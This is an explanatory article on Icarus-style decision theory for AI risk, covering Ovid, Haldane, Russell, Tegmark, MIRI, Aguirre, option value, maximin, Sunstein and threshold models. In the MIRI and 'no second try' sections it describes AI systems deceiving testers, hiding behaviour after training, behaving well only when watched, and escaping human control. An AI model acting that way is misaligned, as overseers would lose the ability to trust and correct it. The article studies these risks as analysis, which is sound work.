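# Icarus and the danger threshold: when it is rational to stop before a limit nobody can see

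## The Icarus story and the decision it stands for

Icarus-style reasoning is a loose name for a family of arguments about decisions in which someone gains by climbing, but climbing past a height that nobody can see in advance ends in ruin. The arguments come from decision theory (the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain), the economics of tipping points and the study of engineering failures. People now apply them mainly to artificial intelligence (AI), where each new generation of systems brings benefits but may also bring us closer to a system that nobody can control.

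The threshold is the height at which the ruin begins. A catastrophe here is a loss that nobody can undo and that ends the chance to learn from it and try again. People who agree on these definitions still disagree widely about what to do. Some would stop well short of the danger. Others would climb until the next step is no longer worth its risk, a point that economists treat as calculable. Some would press on because they think waiting is dangerous too, and others would press on more slowly. A pause is a halt for a stated time or until a stated condition holds, while pacing limits the speed of the climb without halting it.

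### Ovid's two limits

The best-known version of the story is Ovid's, in the eighth book of the *Metamorphoses*. The craftsman Daedalus is a prisoner on Crete, where King Minos controls the land and the sea, so he makes wings for himself and his son Icarus from feathers held together with thread and beeswax. Before they leave, he warns Icarus that moisture will weigh the wings down if he flies too low and the sun will scorch them if he flies too high. He tells him to fly between the two (*inter utrumque vola*). Icarus obeys until they are past Delos and Paros. Then he starts to enjoy himself, leaves his father and climbs. The wax melts, and he falls into the sea. Daedalus finds the feathers on the waves and curses his inventions.

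Most retellings mention the danger from the sun but not from the sea, though a flier who fears only the sun will fly too close to the water. Staying on Crete also had drawbacks. Daedalus never gives a height. Nobody had made this flight before, so he has only his knowledge of wax and wet feathers to go by. He therefore tells Icarus to follow the course he shows, a rule that needs no measurement.

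### Opposite morals

The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane took Daedalus's side in a paper he read to a Cambridge society in February 1923. In *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, Haldane (1924) calls Daedalus "the first modern man" and stresses that the gods never punished him. He gives Icarus one sentence, writing that the son's death "must have weighed lightly" with a man whom Athens had already banished for murdering his nephew.

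To the objection that man with science is like a baby with a box of matches, Haldane answers that applied science makes old evils so destructive that people finally have to end them. He thinks chemists and aircraft designers had done more for international government than centuries of idealists, because they had made war unbearable. He grants that the lesson may take another world war or two, and that there is a fair chance such a war would wreck the prospect of world organization. Mankind would then wait a couple of thousand years for another opportunity, which he regards as a negligible time to a geologist.

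Haldane's argument depends on that concession. It holds if the worst outcome is a long delay, but not if it is a catastrophe that leaves no other opportunity. He had considered that possibility. At the start of the paper, he recalls watching a new star flare up and wonders whether it was "a too successful experiment" by the inhabitants of a distant world. He ends by saying that the future is hopeful only if mankind can adapt its morality to its powers.

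The philosopher Bertrand Russell doubted that it could. Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, writes that Icarus "was destroyed by his rashness" and fears the same end for the populations whom scientists have taught to fly. Science gives rulers and rival nations more power to do what they already want, which he thought was mostly bad. He compares human rivalry to the appetite of domestic dogs, which overeat because they descend from wolves that had to struggle for food. Both appetites formed in scarcity and have no stopping point when it ends. On Russell's account, then, the danger threshold depends on the society, and a kinder or better-governed one could safely take science further. Both he and Haldane thought the world needed a single government. Haldane expected the growing danger to bring one about, while Russell expected it to come only by force and to be cruel at first.

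A century later the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, applied the story to AI. The institute is a nonprofit behind a petition to halt the development of superintelligence. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), Tegmark told an audience in Lisbon that AI gives people "amazing intellectual wings", which they should not squander by "obsessively trying to fly into the sun and build AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is smarter than people and can do virtually any task. For Tegmark, staying below the sun means building "tool AI" for particular jobs, such as curing diseases.

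His reading needs a line between the two, and he thinks the law can draw one, as it does in biotechnology, where safety standards let companies sell medicines while human cloning stays off limits. He also proposes that people write down what a tool must do, then have a powerful AI that nobody trusts build the tool and prove that it meets the description. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so people would not have to understand the rest. The plan's weakness is that the powerful AI must itself be below the threshold, or else the proofs must keep people safe from an AI above it.

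Ralph Losey, an American lawyer who writes about technology, had objected a year earlier, when Tegmark closed a TED talk with the same image. In *Plato and Young Icarus Were Right* (2023), Losey tells Icarus to fly and rewrites the ending so that the boy reaches the sun, gains superintelligence and comes home. The sun, he writes, "will not burn, it will enlighten." Losey combines the claim that the sun is harmless, because AI is a tool and not a creature with aims of its own, with a separate claim that civilization and the environment are already failing, so people cannot wait for the help that advanced AI would bring.

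These two claims are independent, and the one about waiting is much stronger. It is Daedalus's warning about the sea, and someone who takes the danger of the sun seriously can still accept it. Losey offers little support for the claim that the sun is harmless beyond ridiculing the alternative, and rewriting the end of the myth is not evidence for it.

### The decision, and what a threshold for AI might be

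In the general form of Icarus's decision, a decision-maker stands at some level and can gain by going one step higher, but there may be a danger threshold somewhere above. After each safe step, they choose again whether to go up, go up more slowly, or stay. They can learn some things only by going up (learning by doing) and others over time by staying put (learning by waiting). For example, Daedalus could have held a candle to a spare wing to see how easily the wax melted.

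In the AI version of the story, height stands for capability, and the capability frontier is the ability of the most capable systems at a given time. People who believe in a threshold mostly name one of two candidates. The first is loss of human control, the point past which people can no longer correct or stop their AI systems. The second is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people. *Is This the Singularity?* (2026) traces this second idea to the mathematician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" and to the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 predicted machines of superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, raised both candidates in 2026 when he warned that humanity could lose control over unconstrained self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

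The candidates are different kinds of thing. Self-improvement could make capability rise very fast, but it would do harm only through what it led to. Control depends on both the systems and the people running them, so better methods of control would raise the level of capability at which people lose it, just as better wax would have let Icarus fly higher.

### Three states of knowledge

Everyone who hears the story knows that the sun will melt the wax. Real climbers may know much less about the danger, and how much they know changes the problem.

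If the climber knows where the threshold is, as a truck driver knows the posted weight limit of a bridge, there is hardly a decision to make. The climber stops a little below it to leave a margin for error. Tegmark comes nearest to putting AI in this case, because he names AGI as the threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares name superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Adler points out in a review of the book that they are not describing today's systems. But naming the threshold doesn't establish how far away it is. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that superintelligence could emerge in anywhere from one to ten years.

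In practice, most people who warn about AI believe that a threshold exists but cannot say where it is. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that not building advanced AI would deprive humanity of its benefits and that "building it too fast is reckless", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. This is very nearly Daedalus's advice. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, CBS News reported, but his estimate does not specify where the threshold is.

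*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* summarizes a starker picture of this uncertainty from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which humanity draws technologies from an urn like balls. White balls greatly improve human welfare, but there may also be a black one that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. There is no warning before a black ball is drawn, whereas Icarus might at least have felt the air grow warmer as he neared the sun. Much of the argument about AI depends on whether we would notice similar signs as we approached its danger threshold.

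Other people, including Losey, dispute that any threshold exists. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart reports in *Зловещо предупреждение за изкуствения интелект стресна света* (2026) that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the catastrophe warnings as irresponsible and unscientific, and that President Trump called them a hoax. The subtitle of Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) expresses a milder doubt, that being able to imagine a terrible event does not mean it will happen.

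That logic is correct, but it doesn't settle the decision, because doubt comes in degrees. Someone who gives the threshold a 10% chance of existing faces the same problem as a climber who is sure it exists but doesn't know where it is, only with smaller probabilities. The problem goes away only for someone who is nearly certain there is no threshold, or who holds a stronger view. Losey reports in *Move Fast and Fix Things Using AI* that the computer scientist Yann LeCun holds such a view, that smarter systems carry less risk. If LeCun is right, the danger falls as the climber goes higher, and stopping halfway could be the worst choice available.

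### The concepts

The usual starting point for choices like these is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a step has a 99% chance of a gain of 10 and a 1% chance of a loss of 500, its expected value is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9, so by this measure it is worth taking. If the possible loss were 5,000, the expected value would be −40.1 and the step would not be worth taking.

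The decision therefore depends heavily on the size of the loss, and for human extinction the estimates are enormous. The philosopher Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes a calculation by Bostrom that values the loss at more than 10^16 human lives. On that figure, cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad thinks such estimates have inflated the value of reducing the risk. A loss of 10^16 lives would justify caution at almost any probability, so the dispute becomes one about whether to use that figure.

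A catastrophe differs from an ordinary loss in being irreversible. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) defines an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or, similarly, sets human welfare to about zero permanently. Permanence matters even when each bet is favorable. For example, a gambler starts with $100 and in each round stakes all her money on a 60% chance of doubling it. Each round has a positive expected value, and her expected fortune after ten rounds is about $619, but her chance of having any money left is about 0.6%. If she kept some money back each round, she could lose a bet and continue playing.

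The hazard rate is the chance that the catastrophe comes at the next step, given that it has not come yet. If a ladder has ten rungs and exactly one is rotten, with each equally likely to be the one, the hazard rate on the first rung is one in ten. After five sound rungs it is one in five, and after nine the last rung is sure to break. The rate rises even though the ladder hasn't changed, because each sound rung leaves fewer that could be the rotten one.

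Economists who model the danger from AI have to assume how this hazard rate changes, because nobody has observed it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes the rate proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by the same amount each year when consumption grows exponentially. In a variant, the rate levels off at a maximum as consumption grows.

Updating on survival means revising one's beliefs after a clean record, a run of past steps none of which led to a catastrophe. Suppose the ladder described earlier now has only an even chance of having a rotten rung at all. The risk of the first step is then 5%. After five sound rungs, the climber should lower the probability that there is a rotten rung from 50% to 33%. But if there is one, it must be among the five rungs left, so the risk of the next step rises to 6.7%.

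The result reverses if every rung is sound and the doubt is about the climber, who either never slips or has a one-in-ten chance of slipping on each rung, with both equally likely. The first step again carries a 5% risk, but after five safe steps the risk of the next one has fallen to 3.7%. The two climbers should therefore draw opposite lessons from the same record. A record can also look safe when it isn't, because harm can be delayed. Wax takes time to melt, so Icarus kept flying for a while after he had climbed too high. During that time he faced a pending catastrophe, meaning one that a past step has already triggered but that has not yet happened.

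The last distinction, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is between danger that comes from staying and danger that comes from moving. A state hazard builds up with time spent at a given level, whether or not one advances. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses the example of an asteroid strike, which, without any defense, is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. A step hazard comes from advancing to a new level, however long the advance takes. The usual example is the creation of the first superintelligence. In Ovid, the damp air over the sea is a state hazard. The sun is a mixture, because climbing exposes Icarus to the heat and the wax melts as he spends time there.

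State hazards are a reason to leave the dangerous state quickly. With step hazards, whether to hurry or delay depends on what people would do with the extra time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats superintelligence as a step hazard after which total risk would probably stop rising, either because the catastrophe had happened or because the new system could prevent all other catastrophes. Delaying superintelligence therefore leaves humanity exposed to the other risks for longer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs this longer exposure against the time that waiting gives people to find and reduce the dangers of the step.

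Suppose, using invented numbers, that taking the step today carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, each year of preparation lowers that risk by one percentage point, and each year of waiting carries a 0.2% risk of some other catastrophe. Waiting is then safer until another year of preparation would lower the risk by only about 0.2 points. If preparation doesn't lower the risk at all, each year of waiting adds danger.

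## The case for stopping well short of the danger

Most advocates of an immediate halt to AI development accept that nobody knows where the threshold is, and they give this as their reason for stopping. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI will kill us if we respond to it as people ordinarily respond to an unseen danger, by going on carefully and watching for signs of it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, and Soares is its president.

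### The cliff

*Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a web page that accompanies a book, compares humanity to someone sprinting in dark and fog toward a cliff edge an unknown distance ahead. A runner who waits for proof that the edge is near will get that proof by falling. The page allows one exception, which is that people might be able to work safely close to the edge if they understood exactly how intelligence works and how an AI's behavior changes as it grows more capable.

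One threshold they discuss is recursive self-improvement, which could run out of control inside a single laboratory, with no earlier accident to warn everyone else. Their example of an invisible threshold is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzee brains are about a quarter the size of ours and otherwise very similar. A threshold somewhere between the two separates a troop of apes from a society that can walk on the moon, but nobody could have found it by inspecting brains. They argue that AI presents the same problem, because engineers can't predict a new system's specific abilities before running it.

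The chimpanzee comparison proves less than its proponents want it to. The change would have been missed by someone looking only at brains, but stone tools and fire were visible in behavior long before moon rockets, and AI developers do watch behavior. MIRI's *The Problem* answers that people misread the signs. The first systems to cross a dangerous line are usually bad at the new skill. An AI that deceives its testers clumsily gets caught, and some observers conclude that deception by AI is nothing to worry about. If developers then train away the alarming behavior they can see, they may be left with a system that hides it. On this view, there may be plenty of warnings without any of them making people stop in time.

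### The ladder

Transformer's *Book Review* quotes a second analogy from near the end of the book, in which every AI company is climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one before: $10 billion, $50 billion, $250 billion, $1.25 trillion. The top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that "if we can't stop climbing while uncertainty remains, we predictably die."

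The ladder adds a financial motive that the cliff lacks. An owner who cared only about money would keep climbing at any hazard rate below 80%, because a 20% chance of five times the fortune is worth as much as the fortune. For everyone else, the calculation has to include the lives at risk. Even if each of eight billion lives is valued at only $1 million, the step from $250 billion to $1.25 trillion gains $1 trillion and risks $8,000 trillion, so it is worth taking only if the hazard rate is below about 1 in 8,000. An owner and a bystander can therefore agree on the hazard rate and still disagree about whether to climb to the next rung.

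Yudkowsky and Soares's ladder certainly has a fatal rung, so anyone who keeps climbing it will "predictably die." In a real climb, the chance of dying depends on how the risk changes from step to step. If every step carried a 5% risk of death, the chance of surviving 50 steps would be about 8%. If the risk started at 5% and halved with each step, the chance of surviving an endless climb would be about 90%. So Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to think that the risk won't shrink as developers gain experience.

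Their reason is that developers grow AI systems without understanding them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares this to growing a plant. A gardener can supply water, soil and sunlight without knowing anything about DNA, and a developer can adjust billions of numbers until a system gives good answers without knowing how it produces them. Building a bigger system this way doesn't help developers understand what is inside it. This is a fair description of how training works, but researchers could still come to understand these systems by other means, and much of the disagreement with MIRI is about how fast they could do so.

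Using better equipment to climb higher can be a mistake. *AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of a rock climber who you are completely certain will fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. You shouldn't give it to her, because a fall from four feet breaks a few bones and a fall from higher up may kill her. In the same way, safety work that only postpones an AI's failure would let the AI grow more powerful before it fails.

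The example works because she is certain to fall. If the chalk gave her a decent chance of reaching the top, giving it to her could be right. Even MIRI's leaders aren't certain of extinction, though they put the chance at upward of 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. But even if disaster is less than certain, anyone who wants to continue with better safety methods still has to show that those methods make it less likely, and don't just make the fall happen from higher up.

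### Aguirre's gates

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who helped found the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, would stop short of the danger while letting most AI development continue. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) asks governments to close the "gates" to AGI, which he defines as systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the level of top human experts. Systems that lack at least one of these traits can remain tools. A self-driving car, for example, acts on its own but does only one job, and the Go program AlphaGo played better than any human but could do nothing else. Aguirre would still regulate the powerful tools.

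Aguirre thinks the combination is dangerous because it is what lets people run the world. A person in charge of a superintelligence, he writes, would be like a fern in charge of General Motors. The bylaws might require the company to do what the fern wants, but the company would be so much faster and more complicated than the fern that the requirement would mean nothing. He argues for stopping even if control were possible, because a country on the verge of obedient AGI would look like a mortal threat to its nuclear-armed rivals, and they might attack before it succeeded.

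He also explains why the line has to be well short of the danger. Once developers deploy a system, and others learn to match it, nobody can easily take it back. Even before that, a company that has spent a fortune on a system will want to use it, and someone may leak or steal it. Aguirre calls building a system first and then deciding whether it is deeply unsafe "a dangerous road". Stopping takes time, so the more momentum there is behind AI, the further short of the danger the line needs to be. He proposes that developers report the computation that goes into their systems and that governments cap it, because computation is easy to measure. He concedes that it is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk, and that better algorithms could force the cap down.

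Aguirre argues that people would give up little by stopping short of AGI, because tools can provide almost everything humanity wants from AI. AlphaFold, a tool that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of the language model GPT-4. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that language models of GPT-4's generation could by themselves power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". Aguirre also points out that the world already has physicists and doctors, and that good tools would make them much more productive. He admits that some cures would come later and calls this a real loss. But if AGI turns out to offer something that tools can't, people can still build it once they know how to do so safely, and nearly everyone will get the benefit.

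The tools may be harder to contain than this suggests. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. People who stop inside the gates will therefore have to keep working to avoid drifting past them.

### What the argument assumes

Taken together, these arguments rest on four premises:

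1. The loss is final. Nobody recovers from it or learns from it.
2. The threshold gives no reliable warning as people approach it.
3. There is no second try. A method of control has to work the first time people use it on a system that could defeat them.
4. Most of the benefits of AI are available below the threshold.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a superintelligence would have strange goals, but Transformer's reviewer thinks they don't explain well enough why such goals would lead it to exterminate us, given that humans haven't exterminated monkeys. MIRI's explanation is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals, so people would be cleared away like crabgrass on a construction site. This makes extinction a serious possibility, but not a certainty. Aguirre's argument needs only a permanent loss of control, which would also be final, even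 if the machines treated us kindly.

Having no second try doesn't mean people can learn nothing beforehand. Engineers can't repair most space probes after launch, but they get many of them right by planning carefully and testing on the ground. Unlike a probe, however, an AI might behave well because it is being watched. MIRI compares testing a weak or confined system to giving a job candidate power in a board game, where the candidate knows you are looking. You wouldn't learn much about what they would do with real power. How far tests on weaker systems apply to more powerful ones is an empirical question, and calling the attempt a "first try" doesn't answer it.

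The fourth premise gets the least attention, but the argument depends heavily on it. If nearly all the benefits lay above the threshold, someone could accept the other three premises and still think the climb was worth the risk.

Even all four together don't justify stopping without a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Which rule we use hardly matters for MIRI's leaders, because at a 90% chance of extinction, stopping is the right choice under almost any rule. It matters for people who think the chance is much lower, or who think nobody can honestly put a number on it. There are two main candidate rules.

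### Option value

The first argument comes from environmental economics. A government that leaves wild land alone this year can still build on it next year, but if it builds now, it can't get the wilderness back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out what this difference is worth, and the economist Claude Henry did the same independently that year. Their answer became known as quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Economists reason similarly about factories and other business investments, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares the two approaches.

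Here is an example with two periods and invented numbers. A step to a higher level of capability has an 80% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 10 in each period, and a 20% chance of being disastrous and causing a loss of 60. Someone can take the step now, or wait one period and then decide.

| Choice | If the step is safe (80%) | If it is disastrous (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
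| Step now | +20 | −60 | +4 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then step | +10 | −60 | −4 |
| Wait, learn which it is, step only if safe | +10 | 0 | +8 |

Stepping now has a positive expected value, but waiting is worth 8, twice as much, if the first period reveals whether the step is safe. If the person learned nothing by waiting, the best choice afterward would be to stay put, which is worth 0. The quasi-option value is the difference, 8. A person can therefore believe that the step is a good bet, have no special fear of risk, and still be right to wait.

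Aguirre's remark about waiting and rushing is an informal version of this argument. The argument fails if no information arrives during the wait. The OECD lists three conditions that must all hold: the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and there is an opportunity to learn. AI plausibly meets the first two, but it is much less clear that it meets the third. Suppose that research during the wait would catch only some disastrous steps and would never raise a false alarm. With the numbers above, waiting is better than stepping now only if the research would catch more than two-thirds of disastrous steps. If it would catch less than one-third, a person who has waited shouldn't take the step even when the research finds nothing wrong.

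This creates a problem for people who hold the second premise strongly, because the more certain they are that no test would reveal the threshold, the less they can expect to learn by testing during a halt. MIRI hopes instead for a real theory of how to give an AI the right goals, which it says could take several generations of researchers. A long halt has a large option value if such a theory can come from thinking and experimenting at today's level of capability, but if most of what we need comes from learning by doing, we will know about as little after the halt as we did before it.

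The wilderness example is simplest when the choice is between building on all of the land and building on none of it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions change when people can develop any amount in between. AI developers can usually do that by training a slightly more capable system and studying it. If that small step is informative and carries little risk, it may be better than stopping.

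For a loss as large as extinction, most of the case for halting comes from the size of the loss, not from option value. In the example, if the loss from disaster is raised from 60 to anything above 80, stepping now has a negative expected value even without counting option value. Option value adds a reason to treat the halt as a pause for research, since without the chance to learn there would be no reason to revisit the question.

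### Maximin

The second candidate is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of continuing to climb is extinction, while the worst outcome of stopping, if the fourth premise is right, is a poorer and slower future. Under this rule you stop, and you don't have to estimate any probabilities to reach that decision.

The trouble with maximin is that it treats a one-in-ten chance of extinction the same as a one-in-ten-billion chance. Anyone who followed it in daily life would refuse to cross the road to collect a fortune, because a car might hit them. Nobody should live like that, so defenders of the rule have to say when it applies.

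The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's 2006 paper, *A Core Precautionary Principle*, builds on three conditions that John Rawls set out for maximin. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the options that maximin rejects have outcomes nobody could accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, which keeps people from abandoning a plan over a far-fetched danger. Hopster, a philosopher who has applied the principle to climate change, writes that everyone who works on precaution seems to agree about this last requirement, however much they disagree about the rest.

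With AI, the worst outcome is extinction, which is plainly unacceptable. The probability is much less clear. MIRI reports that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, once put the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe from it between 10% and 90%. An estimate that wide is close to having no estimate, but even 10% is high enough to reject the climb by ordinary expected value, without using maximin. Maximin would matter most for someone who won't even say whether the chance is nearer to 10% or to one in a million.

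The condition about gains is harder to satisfy. Aguirre's view meets it because he thinks tools offer nearly all the gains. Losey's view is far from meeting it, because he thinks civilization is failing and needs advanced AI to rescue it. MIRI and its critics also disagree about whether extinction is a realistic outcome. So Gardiner's conditions make maximin much more sensible, but someone who rejects the case for halting will usually reject at least one of the conditions too.

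Other cautious rules also do without probabilities, and they can disagree. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, lists several, including minimax regret. Under that rule, you work out how much worse off each option could leave you than the best choice would have, and pick the option with the smallest gap. Suppose that climbing leads either to a loss of 100 or to a gain of 300, while stopping leads to 0. Maximin favors stopping. Minimax regret favors climbing, because stopping could mean missing a gain of 300, while climbing could leave you only 100 worse off than stopping. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that any single formula, including Gardiner's, can capture what careful people do. It takes its examples from navigation, where careful people follow many different practices.

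### Sunstein's objection

The best-known attack on this kind of reasoning, legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), predates the current argument about AI. It criticizes the precautionary principle, which had spread through environmental law. Milder versions of the principle only rule out using scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay sensible protection, while stronger ones require people who want to do something new to prove that it is safe. The United Nations World Charter for Nature suggested in 1982 that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed."

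Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle leads in no direction at all, because there are risks on every side. If we must avoid any step that might do serious harm, we must also avoid stopping when stopping might do serious harm. Halting AI development could leave diseases uncured and the world less able to deal with other disasters. Enforcing a halt could also be dangerous. Transformer notes that Yudkowsky and Soares want treaties backed by the threat of bombing data centers.

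He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more than missed gains, so they hardly notice a cure that never arrives. They assume that the natural course of things is safe and that danger comes from human meddling. They also focus on outcomes that are easy to picture and ignore how likely those outcomes are. These biases could all affect someone thinking about AI, since extinction by a superintelligence is easier to picture than the patients who would have lived if research had gone a little faster.

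The best reply replaces the strong principle with a narrower rule that puts avoiding unrecoverable losses first. Sunstein accepts that it can make sense to spend a lot to prevent a small chance of disaster, much as people buy insurance. A defender of the halt can argue that a delayed cure is a terrible loss to the people who needed it, but the cure can still arrive, and a society that halted by mistake can start again, whereas nobody can correct anything after a catastrophe. The narrower rule can therefore guide the choice, as long as only one of the options carries a realistic risk of an unrecoverable loss.

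The philosopher Daniel Steel, who defends precaution along related lines, requires that a precaution not be ruled out by the same version of the precautionary principle that justifies it. This test is useful for comparing proposals to halt AI, because some would do better on it than others. Limits that work through chip makers and inspections carry fewer dangers of their own than a ban that nuclear powers enforce on each other by bombing. A supporter of stopping can accept Sunstein's point as advice about how to stop.

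But the reply works only if stopping has no realistic chance of causing a catastrophe too. Sunstein's later paper *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* considers cases where people can't assign probabilities, and names AI as a possible example. He finds maximin tempting in such cases, but warns that removing the worst case may impose high costs, give up possible "miracles", or create new risks that are just as uncertain. If a halt might lead to a war that ended civilization, or might deprive us of the one thing that could have stopped a deadly enough pandemic, then nobody recovers from the worst outcome of either option, and maximin can't decide between them. People would have to judge which catastrophe is more likely, and they adopted maximin because they thought they couldn't make that kind of judgment.

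## The case for climbing until the next step is not worth its risk

Economists who study hidden thresholds assume that a climber can put a probability on each place where the threshold might be, and they calculate how high she should go. Usually she should climb part of the way, stopping when the next step is no longer worth its risk. A small game shows why.

### The climbing game

A climber starts at level 0 and goes up one level at a time. Each level is worth 1 point, so if she stops at level 5, she keeps 5 points. One level is the threshold. If she steps onto it, she loses all her points and takes a further penalty of L.

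If she knows that the threshold is level 8, she stops at 7. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be any level from 1 to 10. If she plans to stop at level n, the chance that she hits the threshold on the way is n/10, so her expected score is

n × (10 − n)/10 − L × n/10.

If L is 0, her expected score is highest when she stops at level 5, at 2.5 points. If L is 4, she should stop at level 3, with an expected score of 0.9. If L is more than 9, any climb has a negative expected score, so she should never start.

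She can reach the same answers one step at a time. Suppose she has arrived safely at level n and the hazard rate of the next step is h. The step gains her 1 point with probability 1 − h. With probability h, it costs her the n points she has, plus L. So it is worth taking if 1 − h is greater than h × (n + L), which is the same as saying that

h < 1/(n + L + 1).

The right-hand side is the highest hazard rate she should accept. It falls as she climbs, because she has more points to lose.

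The table compares this limit with the hazard rate in three versions of the game, all with L = 4. In the first, the threshold is equally likely to be any level from 1 to 10. In the second, every step carries a 10% risk, however many steps came before. In the third, the climber from earlier is equally likely to be someone who never slips or someone who has a 10% chance of slipping on each step.

| Safe steps so far | Highest hazard rate worth accepting | Threshold somewhere from 1 to 10 | Constant 10% risk | Climber who may never slip |
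|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 11.1% | 10% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 12.5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 14.3% | 10% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 16.7% | 10% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 3.7% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 50% | 10% | 3.0% |

With a threshold somewhere in the ten levels, she stops at 3, because by then the hazard rate has risen above the limit. With a constant 10% risk, she stops at 5, where the limit has fallen to 10% and a sixth step would not change her expected score. The climber who may never slip should keep going forever, because her hazard rate never reaches half the limit.

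So a clean record should make a climber bolder only if it lowers the hazard rate fast enough to offset what she now stands to lose. Under Laplace's rule of succession, each success lowers the estimated risk of the next trial, but the rule applies only if the climber is unsure how likely she is to slip.

Doubt about whether the threshold exists raises the stopping point. If there is only a 50% chance that the ten levels include a fatal one, the first climber should stop at level 8 instead of level 3, but still not go to the top.

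The one-step rule leaves out the value of later steps. This does no harm if the hazard rate stays the same or rises, because the steps after one that isn't worth taking are then even worse. But suppose the first step carries a 30% risk and the nine after it are harmless. With L at 4, the first step alone has an expected value of −0.5, so under the rule she stays on the ground. Climbing all ten steps has an expected value of 5.8. If LeCun is right that smarter systems carry less risk, AI is a climb like this one. But he has to be right about the later steps, because they are the only reason to take the first.

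### The general rule

The problem predates the worry about AI. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the economist Kemp, who in 1976 asked how to eat a cake of unknown size. Later models replaced the cake with groundwater, lakes and the climate, and used a quantity that can rise by any amount instead of separate levels.

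Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, give the stopping condition for such models. If the catastrophe comes as soon as someone crosses the threshold, the climber should stop where

marginal gain = hazard rate × damage.

The marginal gain is the immediate benefit of climbing one more unit of height plus the value of living slightly higher from then on. The second part is negative if the height is a quantity of pollution. The hazard rate is now the chance, per unit of height, that the threshold lies just above the present height, given that it is not below it. The damage is the value of staying at the present height forever minus the value of whatever remains after the catastrophe.

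Suppose that staying put is worth 100 a year and that people discount the future at 5% a year. Staying put forever is then worth 2,000. If the catastrophe would leave nothing, the damage is 2,000. If the next unit of height has a 0.1% chance of containing the threshold, the expected loss from climbing it is 2. The unit is worth climbing if its benefits, now and later, add up to more than 2.

The damage includes everything the climber already has, so a contented society has more to lose than a miserable one facing the same hazard rate. Losey's case therefore relies heavily on his claim that civilization is already failing. If he is right, staying put is worth little, and a gamble puts less at risk.

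Caring more about the future doesn't settle whether to keep climbing, because it gives more weight to lasting benefits as well as lasting damage. In the example, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 1% raises the damage from 2,000 to 10,000. But if the next unit of height brings a permanent benefit of 0.2 a year, its value rises by the same proportion, from 4 to 20, and climbing is the right choice at both rates. Patience favors caution when the gain is brief and the loss is permanent. Cures and new knowledge would last, so patience alone is less clearly a reason to stop building AI.

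Uncertainty about the threshold also spreads the danger over many steps, including some that look comfortably low, rather than concentrating it at the best guess. Pannell Discussions' *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (2012) compares two managers who could each prevent a quantity from rising from 0.49 to 0.51. If the manager knows that the threshold lies between those two figures, preventing the rise lowers the probability of a bad outcome by 100%. If that range is only the best guess and the threshold could well be elsewhere, preventing the rise lowers the probability by just 4%. A climber who relaxes until she is near her best guess has therefore already taken much of the risk.

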